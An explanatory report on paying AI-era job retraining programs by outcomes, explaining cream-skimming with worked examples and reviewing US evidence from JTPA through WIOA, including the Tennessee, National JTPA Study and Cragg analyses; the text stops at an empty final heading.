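# Outcome Metrics for AI Reskilling Programs and the Cream-Skimming Problem

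## Paying training programs for results: terms and history

Outcome-based funding of job training ties a provider's money, or its eligibility for money, to its trainees' results, usually completion, a job, and earnings some months after the program. A provider is the college, company or nonprofit that delivers the training. The United States has rewarded results like these in its main public training programs since the 1980s, and governments and foundations have begun to fund retraining for workers affected by AI on similar terms. Paying for AI retraining according to placements and earnings raises the question of whom providers will admit.

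A training provider can improve its results by teaching better or by enrolling people who would have found good jobs anyway, a practice economists call cream-skimming. A funder who sees only the results cannot tell which happened.

### Outcomes and impacts

Suppose a city wants more licensed drivers and pays a driving school for every pupil who passes the road test. One applicant drove for ten years in another country. She has a 90% chance of passing without lessons and a 95% chance after a few. Another applicant has never driven. He has a 10% chance of passing without lessons and a 60% chance after a full course.

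The *outcome* is what happens to a trainee after the program, whatever the cause, which here means passing or failing. The *counterfactual* is the outcome the same person would have had without the school, and the *impact* is the difference between the two. The school raises the experienced driver's chance of passing from 90% to 95% and the beginner's from 10% to 60%, so its impact is 5 percentage points for the experienced driver and 50 for the beginner. A city that wants more licensed drivers should want the school to teach the beginner. But the school profits more from the experienced driver, who earns it a fee 95 times in 100 instead of 60 and takes fewer hours to teach. Admitting her for that reason is *cream-skimming*, which means choosing trainees because they will score well on the measure, not because the program will help them most.

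If the city replaced the fee per pass with a bonus for any school whose pass rate reached 80 percent, that level would be a *performance target*. A school full of beginners would miss it even if it taught them well, so the city could set an *adjusted target* of, say, 55 percent for a school that takes only beginners. If the city also paid something for each enrollment, a school might engage in *parking*, which means signing up a beginner and then giving him hardly any lessons.

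*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) defines Y1 as what a person earns after taking part in a program and Y0 as what that person would have earned otherwise. The impact in any year is Y1 − Y0, and the value of serving someone is the discounted sum of those differences over a working life, minus the cost of the service. Nobody observes both Y1 and Y0 for the same person, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring impact.

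Researchers have not always agreed on whether cream-skimming means selecting people with a high Y0, who would do well without training, or people with a high Y1. Heckman and colleagues prefer Y1 because it is what targets reward. The two definitions largely overlapped in the US program they studied. People there differed far more in Y0 than in how much they gained from training, so a high Y1 mostly reflected a high Y0. Heckman and colleagues also do not treat cream-skimming as harmful by definition. If the people who score well are also the people whom training helps most, a provider that selects for high scores will admit the right trainees. Data are needed to tell whether the two groups are the same.

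### Who does what in US public training

The Department of Labor heads the US system. It gives states grants by formula, defines the outcomes they must report, and negotiates the levels they must reach. State agencies pass most of the money on to local areas and keep a list of approved providers. In each local area, a board with a business majority sets the strategy and career centers serve the public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal, State, and Local Roles in the Public Workforce System* (2025) describes. The rest of this account uses "training agency" for the local public office that admits people to a federal program and pays for or runs the services. The provider teaches the course, and the participant usually receives an individual training account, a kind of voucher for a course on the state's list.

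So a would-be trainee may need to be accepted by both the agency and the provider. In the 1980s and 1990s, most training agencies hired outside organizations that both selected the participants and delivered the services, according to Courty, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) in *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design*. Vouchers later gave participants a say in the choice of course, though agency staff still decide who gets a voucher.

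Under the two earlier laws described below, a formula based on unemployment and poverty set states' basic grants, regardless of how much their trainees went on to earn. Results affected only a small part of the funding, through bonuses and penalties.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Titles I and III National Performance Summary* counts more than 2.7 million participants in the year to June 2025 across the public employment service and the programs for adults, displaced workers and youth. Over 1.3 million of them reported a barrier to employment. Of the 250,160 participants in the adult program, 73 percent reported a low income. People who use only the self-service tools do not count as participants, and their later jobs and earnings do not enter the results.

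### From JTPA to WIOA

In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to retrain workers whose jobs had been taken over by technology, though most of the money later went to training for low-income people and welfare recipients. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 gave decision-making to cities and counties and, at its peak in 1978, supported about 755,000 public service jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Workforce Investment Act and the One-Stop Delivery System*. Officials were still drafting performance standards for that program when Congress abolished it. Its successor, the *Job Training Partnership Act* (JTPA) of 1982, introduced numerical outcome targets.

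Congress wrote JTPA mainly for the poor. To enter its largest program a person had to be "economically disadvantaged", which in practice meant receiving welfare or food stamps or living on a low family income. Up to 10 percent of participants could come from outside that group if they faced some other barrier, such as limited English or a criminal record. A separate title of the act covered displaced workers, people who had lost a job because the work disappeared and not through any fault of their own. (US statutes call them "dislocated workers".)

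In the act's section on performance, Congress first defined success as impact. It described job training as "an investment in human capital and not an expense" and defined the basic measure of success for adults as the gain in employment and earnings, and the fall in welfare dependency, "resulting from participation in the program". It then gave the Secretary of Labor a list of factors from which to build the actual standards: placement in an unsubsidized job, staying in that job, higher earnings, and fewer families on welfare. An office can record all of these even if it doesn't know how participants would have done without the program.

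By the late 1980s, the Labor Department had turned the list into a dozen measures. For adults, they included the share employed on the day of exit, their average wage that day, the cost per person placed, and the share employed 13 weeks later. Exit is the date a participant is counted as having left the program. In 1988 and 1989, each state had to use at least eight of the twelve measures. After 1992, the department banned the cost measures and measured all outcomes 13 weeks after exit.

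Congress set aside 6 percent of each state's allotment for training agencies that exceeded their targets. In a sample from 1987 that Heckman and colleagues present, the average award was about $120,000, or 7 percent of the agency's budget, and the largest was 57 percent of the agency's budget. Agencies had to spend at least 70 percent of an award on training. They could use the rest for staff pay, though there is little evidence that they paid large bonuses. An agency that missed its targets received technical help from the state. If it missed them again the next year, the governor had to impose a reorganization and could hand the program to someone else.

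Congress also told these agencies whom to serve. Each local plan had to offer training to "those who can benefit from, and who are most in need of," it. The person most in need is the one who would earn least without help (the lowest counterfactual), while the person who can benefit most is the one whose earnings training would raise most (the largest impact). These may be different people, and agencies had to choose because the annual budget covered less than 3 percent of those eligible. The targets also gave agencies a reason to choose applicants with the best expected outcomes, who might be neither the neediest nor those with the most to gain. Congress anticipated some of this, so it let governors vary the targets according to the population served and wanted the bonus money to include incentives for serving "hard-to-serve individuals". Ten years later it returned to the problem with the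 *Job Training Reform Amendments of 1992* (1992), whose stated purpose was to improve services to that group.

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) replaced JTPA in July 2000. It opened basic job-search help at career centers to anyone, regardless of income, but made training harder to get. Under an approach known as "work first", participants had to try the basic services and then more intensive counseling before an agency could consider them for a course. WIA also dropped the requirement that local areas spend a minimum share of their funds on training, which under JTPA had been 70 percent at first and 50 percent after 1992.

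WIA also measured results longer after people left the program. The U.S. Department of Labor's guidance to states listed 17 required measures, including two customer satisfaction surveys. The main measures for adults were whether they had a job in the first quarter after exit, whether they still had a job in the third, and how their earnings compared with their earnings before the program. For displaced workers, the earnings measure was the share of the old wage that the new job replaced. Rewards now went to states instead of local agencies. A state that reached at least 80 percent of its target on every measure, and 100 percent on average in each program area, could apply for a grant of $750,000 to $3 million. A state that fell short two years in a row risked losing 5 percent of its WIA money.

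The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) has been in force since 2015. Its adult program is open to anyone aged 18 or over, with priority for training going to people on low incomes and some other groups. The act measures jobs and earnings later still, in the second and fourth quarters after exit, along with credentials, skill gains and staying with the same employer. States negotiate their targets with the Labor Department, now with the help of a statistical model. Local administrators generally supported this change, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Workforce Investment Act Accountability System* (2016).

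A federal push to tie funding more closely to results has revived the old argument just as AI begins to change the demand for workers. In 2025 the U.S. Departments of Labor, Commerce, and Education complained in *America's Talent Strategy* that training providers with poor outcomes keep their federal funds. They said they would promote pay-for-performance contracts, which WIOA already allows but local areas seldom use, and implement Workforce Pell, which extends federal student grants to short job courses. They also announced AI-focused pilots for rapid retraining and an AI Workforce Research Hub. If more of a provider's income depends on outcomes, the provider can earn more both by teaching well and by choosing its trainees carefully.

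### Why governments count quick outcomes

Congress asked for measures of impact in 1982, but the Labor Department used measures of outcomes, chiefly because reliable estimates of impact were, in the words of one chapter in the volume by Heckman and colleagues, "prohibitively costly to obtain". Estimating impact requires estimating what would have happened to participants without the program. The most trusted method is to admit some applicants and turn others away by lottery, then follow both groups. The department did this in the late 1980s in the National JTPA Study, with about 20,000 people at 16 training agencies. Such studies take years and need expensive specialists. Lotteries also attract political objections, and economists disagree about the methods that do without them.

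A placement rate has none of these drawbacks. States now compute employment and earnings from wage records they already hold for unemployment insurance, and the data match becomes routine once it is running. The figures also arrive quickly, so a manager who has replaced a provider can soon see whether results improved. A finding that arrives five years later is too late to motivate or inform anyone.

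Another argument for outcome targets has little to do with evaluation. Legislators cannot write rules that match every applicant to the right course, because local staff know far more about the applicants and local employers. A target lets legislators set the goal and leave the matching to staff. Heckman and colleagues take this argument seriously, and it is a good one, but the discretion it protects also makes cream-skimming possible.

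Staff are also better at predicting outcomes than impacts. Heckman and colleagues cite work by Stephen Bell and Larry Orr (2002) on a program that trained welfare recipients, in which caseworkers forecast reasonably well how applicants would fare without training but very poorly how much the training would add. An agency that tried to admit people by impact would therefore be guessing much of the time, while one that admitted them by expected outcome would often be right.

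All this makes the short-run outcome an understandable choice, but how well it indicates impact depends on how closely the two are correlated. They can diverge when, for example, a program persuades a laid-off clerk to get further schooling, which lowers her earnings this year but may raise them for the next twenty.

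## How outcome targets reward choosing workers over training them

Suppose a training agency has money for 100 places and many more applicants, who come in two types. Type A applicants find work 80% of the time without training and 84% with it. Type B applicants find work 35% of the time without training and 50% with it. Training therefore raises the employment rate by 4 percentage points for type A and 15 points for type B.

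If the agency gives all 100 places to type A, 84 trainees will have jobs afterward, but 80 of them would have found jobs anyway, so the training adds only 4. If it gives all the places to type B, only 50 trainees will have jobs, but the training adds 15.

Now suppose the funder rewards the agency if at least 70% of its 100 trainees find work. If all of them were type B, the agency would miss that target by 20 points. To reach it, the agency has to admit at least 59 type A trainees, which leaves at most 41 places for type B. With 59 type A and 41 type B trainees, about 70 will find work, and the training will have added about 8.5 jobs, a little over half of what it would have added if all 100 trainees were type B.

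| Who gets the 100 places | Trainees who find work | Jobs the training adds | Reaches the 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 type B | 50 | 15 | No |
| 59 type A, 41 type B | 70 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 100 type A | 84 | 4 | Yes |
| 100 type A, in a course that teaches nothing | 80 | 0 | Yes |

A useless course easily meets the 70% target if type A applicants fill it, and would still meet it with 78 type A and 22 type B applicants. An agency that admitted only type B applicants would have to double their chance of finding work, from 35% to 70%, to earn the same reward.

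### The general model

Heckman and colleagues set out the general case in a 2002 paper. Each year an agency meets a new group of eligible people and has one chance to train them. As before, Y1 and Y0 are a person's earnings with and without training. (In the example, the outcome is having a job instead of earnings.) The agency can spend more or less on each trainee, and Y1 depends both on Y0 and on e, the amount of help:

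Y1 = f(Y0, e)

Each trainee costs a fixed amount k plus c(e), the cost of the help, and the total cannot exceed the agency's budget, B. An agency that cared only about impact would choose the group, and the help for each member of it, that gave the largest sum of

(Y1 − Y0, discounted over a working life) − c(e) − k

In principle, the agency would work out the best way to divide the money within every possible group of trainees, then compare the groups. No real agency could do this, because it would need to know what each applicant will earn for decades, with and without training. In the model, the agency therefore maximizes its best forecast of the sum, using what it knows about each applicant when it decides.

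The reward enters next. The agency receives an amount R if its trainees' average Y1, in the first period after training, reaches a threshold τ. Since Y1 is Y0 plus the impact, the condition for winning is

average Y0 + average impact ≥ τ

A point of Y0 adds as much to an agency's score as a point of impact. But an agency can raise its average Y0 just by admitting different people, whereas it has to teach to raise its average impact. In the example, replacing one type B trainee with a type A trainee adds 0.34 to the expected number of placements. Giving a trainee the full course instead of a useless one adds only 0.15 for type B and 0.04 for type A. Choosing trainees is therefore the quicker way to raise the score, and it may well be cheaper too.

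The threshold applies only to the first period after training, so the timing of a gain matters as well as its size. The target counts against an applicant who would go on to further schooling, like the laid-off clerk mentioned earlier. Heckman and colleagues point out that it also favors an applicant whose only gain from the agency's help is finding a well-paid job a week or two sooner.

The agency must also choose its trainees before it knows how they will do. With 59 type A and 41 type B trainees, the expected number of placements is just over 70, but luck will often move the actual number by about four in either direction. The agency's chance of reaching the target is therefore only a little better than even. To be about 90% sure of reaching it, the agency would have to admit roughly 73 type A trainees, and the training would then add only about 7 jobs.

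### Is the reward worth it?

In the model, the reward goes into the agency's training budget for the next year, not to its staff. So even an agency that cares only about impact might cream-skim, if the extra money would let it do enough good next year to make up for the harm this year.

On the numbers above, it would need a lot of money. By admitting 59 type A applicants instead of 100 type B, the agency gives up about 6.5 added jobs. To win those back it would need money for about 44 extra type B places the next year. The average JTPA award in the 1987 sample, 7 percent of an agency's budget, would buy 7 places and add about one job. The largest, at 57 percent, would have been worth the trouble. These figures are generous to the reward, since they assume that the agency is sure to win and that it can fill all the extra places with type B. (The latter was roughly true of JTPA, where people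 trained with award money did not count toward the next year's results.)

So an agency devoted purely to impact would usually have ignored a target like this one. But real agencies cared about the targets because they could spend award money more flexibly than their regular budget, valued the recognition, and faced reorganization if they failed two years in a row.

In the model, an agency that has just won a reward has more money to spend on its next trainees, so it is more likely to win again. Agencies that try for the reward and miss it have changed whom they admit without receiving any money. If the reward is large but few agencies win it, total impact across all agencies can fall, because the losing agencies may give up more impact by changing their admissions than the winners add by spending the reward.

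### When cream-skimming does harm

In the example, defining cream-skimming by Y0 (the outcome without training) is equivalent to defining it by Y1 (the outcome with training), because type A applicants do better than type B in both cases. More generally, the two definitions are equivalent whenever training does not change people's ranking, so that someone who would rank 30th out of 100 without training also ranks 30th with it.

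Selecting people on their outcomes without training (Y0) differs from selecting on their outcomes with it (Y1) if training changes how they rank. For example, type C, perhaps skilled immigrants who lack only a local license, might find work 20% of the time without training and 90% with it. An agency that selected on Y0 would take them last. An agency that selected on Y1 would take them first, and rightly, because training helps them most. An outcome target rewards choosing type C just as it rewards choosing type A.

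Whether pursuing the target does harm depends on how impact varies with Y0. Heckman and colleagues work through the cases, assuming at first that every trainee costs the same and that the agency initially cares only about impact.

Suppose training raises everyone's chance of work by 10 points. Then 100 trainees of any type yield 10 added jobs, and an agency can chase the target without reducing its total impact. But it will serve only the applicants who were best off to begin with, so the harm is to fairness and not to efficiency. (Even here, if gains arrive sooner for some people than for others, the agency will prefer those whose gains come early enough to count.)

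If impact rises with Y0, the people who score best also gain most, and the target changes nothing. If impact is unrelated to Y0, the target does some damage, because the agency will pass over some people with large gains for others who would have done well anyway. The damage is worst if impact falls as Y0 rises, as with types A and B. The agency then has many low-gain, high-scoring applicants to choose instead of the people it ought to serve, and both efficiency and fairness suffer.

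Two facts about JTPA limited the harm skimming could do. With few exceptions, applicants had to be poor, so agencies that skimmed were mostly choosing somewhat less poor people over very poor ones. There were also dozens of other public programs, some of which may have suited the hardest-to-place applicants better. Neither fact offers much reassurance about a program for displaced workers, who may range from a laid-off engineer with savings to a laid-off clerk with none.

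### Whom to admit, how much to spend, how many to serve

The agency decides whom to admit, how much to spend on each trainee, and how many people to serve, and an outcome target affects all three decisions.

Without a target, an agency that wanted the most impact would divide its limited budget so that the last dollar spent on each trainee added the same amount to lifetime earnings. If the agency is rewarded for its placement rate, it also has to consider how much that dollar adds to next year's rate. This favors help with a quick payoff, such as job-search coaching, over a long classroom course. It also weakens the case for spending much on type A trainees, since 80% of them will find work whatever the agency does. If the target is for the group's average, an agency that expects to do little for a hard-to-place type B applicant would rather reject him than enroll him and give him little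 help, because enrolling him lowers its placement rate.

The higher the fixed cost of each trainee, the more sense it makes to serve fewer people and do more for each. If the cost of extra help per person rises quickly, it is better to serve more people and give each one less. The target adds a reason to turn people away because it depends on an average, not a total. Suppose the agency in the example can attract only 50 type A applicants. It can then admit at most 35 of type B without its placement rate dropping below 70%, so 15 of its 100 places stay empty. Filling them with type B applicants would add more than 2 jobs, but the agency would lose its reward.

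### Staff who would rather help the neediest

Heckman and colleagues allow the agency to have aims beyond impact and rewards, including how many people it serves and what kind of people they are. Politicians may want to serve as many voters as possible, or to be seen helping workers from a plant that has just closed. Caseworkers may want to help whoever is worst off. If all of these people wanted the same thing as the funder, the funder could hand over the money without setting a target.

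States, local governments and training providers help carry out federal programs, and their aims can differ, as Barnow and Smith (2004) describe in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*. A state may want to support its community colleges, and a local government may give each person too little training so that it can reach more people. For-profit providers will follow the incentives in the targets, whether or not these serve the program's goals, while nonprofits may put a particular community or the hardest-to-serve clients first.

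Cream-skimming is weaker when caseworkers prefer to admit the neediest applicants. In the example, if the reward means little to these caseworkers, they will admit 100 type B applicants and miss the target. If it means a lot, they will admit 59 type A applicants (or somewhat more, to be safe) and then stop admitting them, because exceeding a simple threshold earns no extra reward. Either way, they admit more type B applicants than they would if the agency wanted the highest possible placement rate. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) reports that caseworkers at the JTPA agency in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to accept the applicants with the poorest earnings prospects, despite the targets.

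Such caseworkers protect the program's impact if training helps the neediest applicants most, but it may not. Suppose instead that training raises type A's chance of work from 80% to 95% and type B's only from 35% to 40%. Caseworkers who admit 100 type B applicants add 5 jobs. A 70% target would require them to admit at least 55 of type A, and the training would then add 10.5 jobs. The target more than doubles the program's impact because it stops caseworkers from admitting only type B applicants out of kindness.

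Caseworkers predict impact so poorly that they can at most favor the strongest applicants or the neediest. The better choice depends on how impact varies with Y0, the outcome an applicant would have without the program. Caseworkers are poorly placed to learn this because they rarely see what happens to the people they serve.

### Other jobs with the same problem

The problem with training targets is an example of a general problem in the economics of incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. In its model, incentive pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among those duties. Its leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever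 the test leaves out, such as curiosity or good writing.

One of their results concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous, and the job is worthless without some care. If speed and care compete for the contractor's time, any bonus for finishing early will lead the contractor to stop taking care. The best contract is then a flat fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof depends on the assumption that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

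A placement rate differs from a deadline because good teaching raises it, but selecting trainees who are easier to place raises it too. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) analyzes contracts that base pay on something other than what the employer actually wants. It finds that they generally fall short of the ideal, by an amount that depends on how the measure relates to the real objective. In the example, better teaching raises placements and added jobs by the same amount. Replacing a type B trainee with one of type A raises expected placements by 0.34 but lowers expected added jobs by 0.11. The placement rate therefore tracks the value of an agency's teaching but not of its admissions choices. If the agency had no say over who enrolled, and the mix of applicants stayed the same from year to year, it could improve its rate only by training people better.

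Baker's later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), describes performance measures by how distorted and how risky they are. A placement rate is distorted because an agency can raise it without helping anyone, and risky because an agency with 100 trainees can miss its target through bad luck.

A funder who took the contractor result at face value would pay agencies a flat amount and stop rewarding outcomes. Barnow and Smith point out that this leaves local governments and providers free to spend the money on their own aims, within the eligibility rules and the norms of their profession. Reimbursing their costs instead would encourage them to overspend. Flat funding would work well at an agency whose staff want to train type B applicants and know how, but a provider that cares only about profit could take the same payment, enroll anyone who applied, and teach them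 very little.

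## Whom JTPA offices enrolled

Around 1990 Elizabeth Dole, then the labor secretary, called JTPA the most successful training program the country had undertaken, because 68 percent of the people who finished it found jobs. Critics replied that agencies had reached that figure by admitting people who were easy to place. In theory, agencies had a reason to do this, but economists disagree about how much of it happened, largely because they compared JTPA's trainees with different groups of people.

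### Tennessee's trainees and the people who qualified

Tennessee kept unusually good records of its trainees. In *Reality or Illusion* (1992), Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond compared 9,109 poor adults who entered JTPA's main program there in 1987 with 1,335 Tennesseans whose low income or benefits made them eligible. They drew the second group from the Current Population Survey, a national household survey.

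| Characteristic | Share of trainees | Share of eligible adults | Effect on a trainee's chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 36% | 73% | −13 points |
| Lives in one of the state's four big urban areas | 24% | 62% | −17 points |
| Receives disability benefits | 4% | 12% | −19 points |
| Receives family welfare | 13% | 12% | −14 points |
| Receives unemployment insurance | 7% | 2% | +7 points |
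| Female | 57% | 58% | −6 points |
| Black | 22% | 34% | None |

The last column shows how each characteristic changed the chance of finding a job within three months of completing the course, with the other characteristics held constant. Disability recipients, city residents and dropouts were among the hardest people to place, and all three groups were underrepresented among trainees. But mothers on welfare were about as hard to place as dropouts, and agencies enrolled slightly more than a proportionate share of them. Women in general got a proportionate share of places. Anderson and colleagues conclude that agencies did cream-skim but were not simply trying to maximize their placement rate.

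In *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) estimated that Tennessee's placement rate would have fallen from 71 percent to about 62 if the state had picked its trainees at random from the eligible adults. Cream-skimming could therefore account for perhaps nine points of the program's placement rate, less than its critics had supposed. (The 1992 draft estimated a larger fall, from 69 percent to 57.) Training only high school dropouts would have cut the rate by nearly a quarter. The 62 percent is still an outcome rather than an impact, because it includes trainees who would have found jobs without the program.

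Even the nine points probably overstate the effect of agencies' choices among applicants. In the 1992 draft, more than a third of the gap arose because city residents got few of the state's training places. That shortage mostly reflects how places were spread around the state. Each agency served its own area, so one in a farming county could hardly have filled its places with people from Memphis.

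The shortage of dropouts accounted for another third of the gap, but this result depends heavily on the survey's estimate that dropouts made up 73 percent of eligible adults. An earlier paper by the same three economists and a fourth put them at 58 percent of Tennessee's disadvantaged workers, which would make the shortage much smaller.

Staff may also have picked people for qualities missing from the records, such as drive. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by checking whether people who were unexpectedly likely to get into the program were also unexpectedly likely to find a job. They found almost no relationship, but their estimate is so imprecise that they could have missed a fairly strong one.

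The most serious difficulty is that comparing trainees with everyone eligible cannot separate the choices of staff from those of applicants. Suppose a county has 1,000 eligible adults, 300 of them high school graduates and 700 dropouts. If 90 graduates and 60 dropouts apply, and the agency picks trainees by lottery, about 60 percent of its trainees will be graduates. Because graduates are only 30 percent of the eligible adults, the agency will seem to have cream-skimmed heavily even though its staff did not choose any of the trainees.

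The mistake can also hide a preference for graduates. If 20 graduates and 180 dropouts apply for 100 places, an agency could admit every graduate and turn away 100 dropouts. Only 20 percent of its trainees would be graduates, so the agency would seem to have favored dropouts.

### Five steps into the program

To separate these choices, Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, split participation into five steps. A person had to be eligible for JTPA, know about it, apply, be accepted, and finally enroll. For someone with a given age, schooling and so on, the chance of taking part is the product of the chances of passing each step:

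P(takes part) = P(eligible) × P(aware, if eligible) × P(applies, if aware) × P(accepted, if applied) × P(enrolls, if accepted)

Staff had real influence over only two of these steps, acceptance and enrollment, and even then applicants could drop out because they found a job, fell ill or lost patience. Congress set the eligibility rules. Awareness depended mainly on friends, other public programs and a person's own interest in training, and applicants decided whether to apply.

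Marketing budgets were small, so Heckman and Smith doubt that agencies had much effect on who applied by advertising only where they expected strong applicants. Adults in families on food stamps were also more likely to have heard of the program than similar adults in other families, by 16 percentage points for men and 13 for women. An agency trying to attract the most employable people would have had little reason to produce that pattern.

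The data come mostly from the National JTPA Study, the lottery experiment of the late 1980s. At four of its 16 sites (Corpus Christi, Fort Wayne, Jersey City and Providence), interviewers also questioned eligible people who were not taking part. The study had no information on ineligible people, so Heckman and Smith used a national survey for the first step. They also had to treat application and acceptance as a single step, and counted anyone who reached the lottery as having passed it.

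Few eligible people knew about the program. Among those not taking part, only 35 percent of men, 42 percent of women and 47 percent of young people had heard of it. Many who had heard of it thought they did not qualify, so only 13 percent of the men knew both that the program existed and that they could apply. (Interviewers asked about JTPA by its local name. Someone who vaguely knew that the government paid for training would have counted as unaware.)

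Awareness was especially low among people who had left school before completing tenth grade. Men in this group were 10 percentage points less likely than high school graduates to have heard of JTPA, and women were 18 points less likely. Their low incomes made them more likely to be eligible, but among women the later steps offset this almost exactly, so the least educated women took part at about the same overall rate as high school graduates.

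Among eligible adults, the least educated were less likely than high school graduates to be accepted into JTPA. Differences in awareness of the program account for 76 percent of that gap among women and 33 percent among men. The rest arose between hearing of the program and being accepted. Some of it could be cream-skimming, or men with little schooling may not have wanted to return to a classroom, and the data are insufficient to separate the two explanations. *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program* (Heckman and Smith 2003), an earlier version of the analysis, concludes that some apparent cream-skimming by staff reflected differences in who knew about JTPA, and that this casts doubt on studies that compare trainees with everyone eligible.

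That criticism applies to only part of the Tennessee result. In the four-site data, people who had finished tenth or eleventh grade were nearly as aware of JTPA as high school graduates. Anderson and colleagues also counted people with that much schooling as dropouts, so low awareness probably explains the absence of the least educated better than that of dropouts in general.

The strongest predictor of acceptance was a recent change in employment. Among men who knew about JTPA, those who had recently gone from a job to unemployment were 33 percentage points more likely to be accepted than men in steady work. For men who had been unemployed for more than six months, the difference was 15 points. For women, the two differences were about the same. An agency pursuing placements would prefer a man who had just lost his job, since his recent employment suggests he will find another one. But he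 was probably also looking for help wherever he could get it.

### Enrolling people once they had found a job

Staff had the most power, and the most to gain, at the last step, enrollment. Only formally enrolled people counted toward an agency's targets, and the agency could largely decide when to enroll them. Heckman and Smith report that agencies sometimes helped people look for work and enrolled them only after they had found a job, which kept those who never found one out of the figures. For subsidized on-the-job training, an agency could wait until an employer had agreed to take the trainee, and for classroom courses it could wait to see who turned up.

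This is a powerful way to select on outcomes, because staff can wait to see who succeeds instead of having to predict it. It also means that a placement rate could rise without any change in the kind of people who come to the office.

If agencies made much use of this, enrollment should have been lower where they relied on job-search help and on-the-job training. Heckman and Smith think it was, and consider this their best evidence of cream-skimming. In Fort Wayne, which relied heavily on on-the-job training, accepted men were 16 percentage points less likely to enroll than similar men in Corpus Christi, and accepted women were 23 points less likely. In Jersey City, the gaps were 27 points for men and 29 for women.

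The four sites do not fit this explanation well, however. Heckman and Smith attribute Corpus Christi's high enrollment partly to its emphasis on classroom training, but by their own figures its staff recommended on-the-job training for about half of the people they accepted and classroom training for only a third. Jersey City had the lowest enrollment of the four, even though its staff recommended classroom training most often, for 46 percent. With only four sites, the differences could easily have come from the local economy or how each office was run.

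Applicants' characteristics give mixed evidence of cream-skimming. Women on food stamps were 5 points less likely to enroll than other accepted women, and young men who had never worked were 13 points less likely than those with a job. Both patterns are consistent with cream-skimming. Adults with family incomes above $15,000 were 10 to 14 points more likely to enroll than those with less than $3,000, but JTPA seldom paid trainees a stipend, so families with some money could better afford to have someone in class. Accepted adults who had not finished high school enrolled at rates within 5 points of similar graduates, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Staff therefore do not seem to have screened out dropouts at enrollment, the step they controlled most, though they may have done so at other steps.

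Overall, black adults and black youth took part at higher rates than whites, because they were more likely to be eligible and to know about the program. But the step-by-step approach showed that in three of the four groups Heckman and Smith studied (men, women, young men and young women), they were then less likely than whites to get through acceptance and enrollment. Staff discretion may have been one reason. It is not clear that the targets caused the gap, since black trainees in Tennessee found jobs as often as similar white trainees.

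Heckman and Smith call all this evidence only suggestive. People with good prospects may pass a step more often because staff chose them or because they were more persistent. Even if they pass it less often, staff may have favored them, but other factors outweighed that preference.

### States with stronger and weaker rewards

Isolating the staff's influence on enrollment requires something that changes what staff gain from selective enrollment but not who applies. *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting* (Cragg 1995; later version published in a journal in 1997) uses differences between states for this purpose. The Labor Department chose the performance measures, but governors decided how to reward and punish agencies. In some states an agency had to meet many targets to earn an award, and in others only a few. Some states also let agencies that narrowly missed their targets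 appeal on the ground that their trainees or local economy had been unusually difficult.

Cragg took these rules from a 1986 survey of state officials and combined them with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which interviewed the same young Americans every year. The sample contained 467 spells of training under JTPA or its predecessor, CETA, and between 737 and 3,945 eligible people in each year. The youth survey recorded what share of the time since leaving school each person had spent working. Agency staff could ask applicants about this, but the federal formula for adjusting targets did not include it, so an agency could admit people with more work experience without facing a higher target.

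JTPA generally enrolled people with less work experience. Cragg calculates that among black male dropouts in their early twenties in a state with 4 percent unemployment, a man who had worked 10 percent of the time since leaving school was almost three times as likely to be in JTPA as a similar man who had worked 60 percent of the time. At 12 percent unemployment, the less experienced man was slightly less likely to be in the program. Cragg attributes this to layoffs, which bring more and better applicants and let agencies be choosier, though experienced people may also have applied more often when jobs were scarce.

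Reward rules made a smaller difference. In states with low unemployment and no appeals, the less experienced man was 2.8 times as likely to take part where agencies had to meet few targets and 2.3 times as likely where they had to meet many. In states that allowed appeals, the ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.3. Where unemployment was high, stricter rules hardly changed the ratio. Even where Cragg finds cream-skimming, agencies still mostly enrolled inexperienced people, though somewhat less so.

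There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- The survey shows who took part but not who applied, so Cragg has to assume that the reward rules did not affect applications. He checked that the rules were unrelated to the average work experience in each state, which helps but does not settle the matter.
- Of the four features of state policy that he measured, only the number of targets and the right of appeal had much explanatory power. The size of the awards and the threat of sanctions had little, and neither did most of the test scores he tried in place of work experience.
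- States that allowed appeals under JTPA already had a similar pattern of enrollment under CETA, before the appeals existed. The apparent benefit of appeals may partly reflect older differences between the states.
- The average amount of selection by experience did not change measurably when JTPA replaced CETA, although JTPA was the first of the two to reward results.

Still, Cragg's study is the only one of these that compares agencies under stronger and weaker rewards, and the comparison without appeals matched the theory's prediction. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (Cragg 1993), calls the evidence of selection strong. The evidence does seem strong that selection happened, but not that it was large.

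Cragg also asked whether agencies were choosing the people who gained most, using the pre/post earnings gain (a trainee's earnings after the program minus their earnings before it). Under JTPA, less experienced trainees gained about $2,100 a year more than experienced ones, so agencies that favored experience were choosing people with smaller gains. Gains were also $1,100 to $2,700 larger in states with stricter reward rules, and in Cragg's simulations this more than made up for the worse selection.

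The estimates behind that last result are too imprecise to rule out no effect. More importantly, a pre/post gain doesn't measure a program's impact, because people in their early twenties usually earn more each year even without training, and those who have barely worked have the most room to improve. Cragg acknowledges that his gains are far larger than those in studies that estimate the counterfactual. The lottery results from the National JTPA Study are a much better guide to who benefited.

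### The agency that took the weakest applicants

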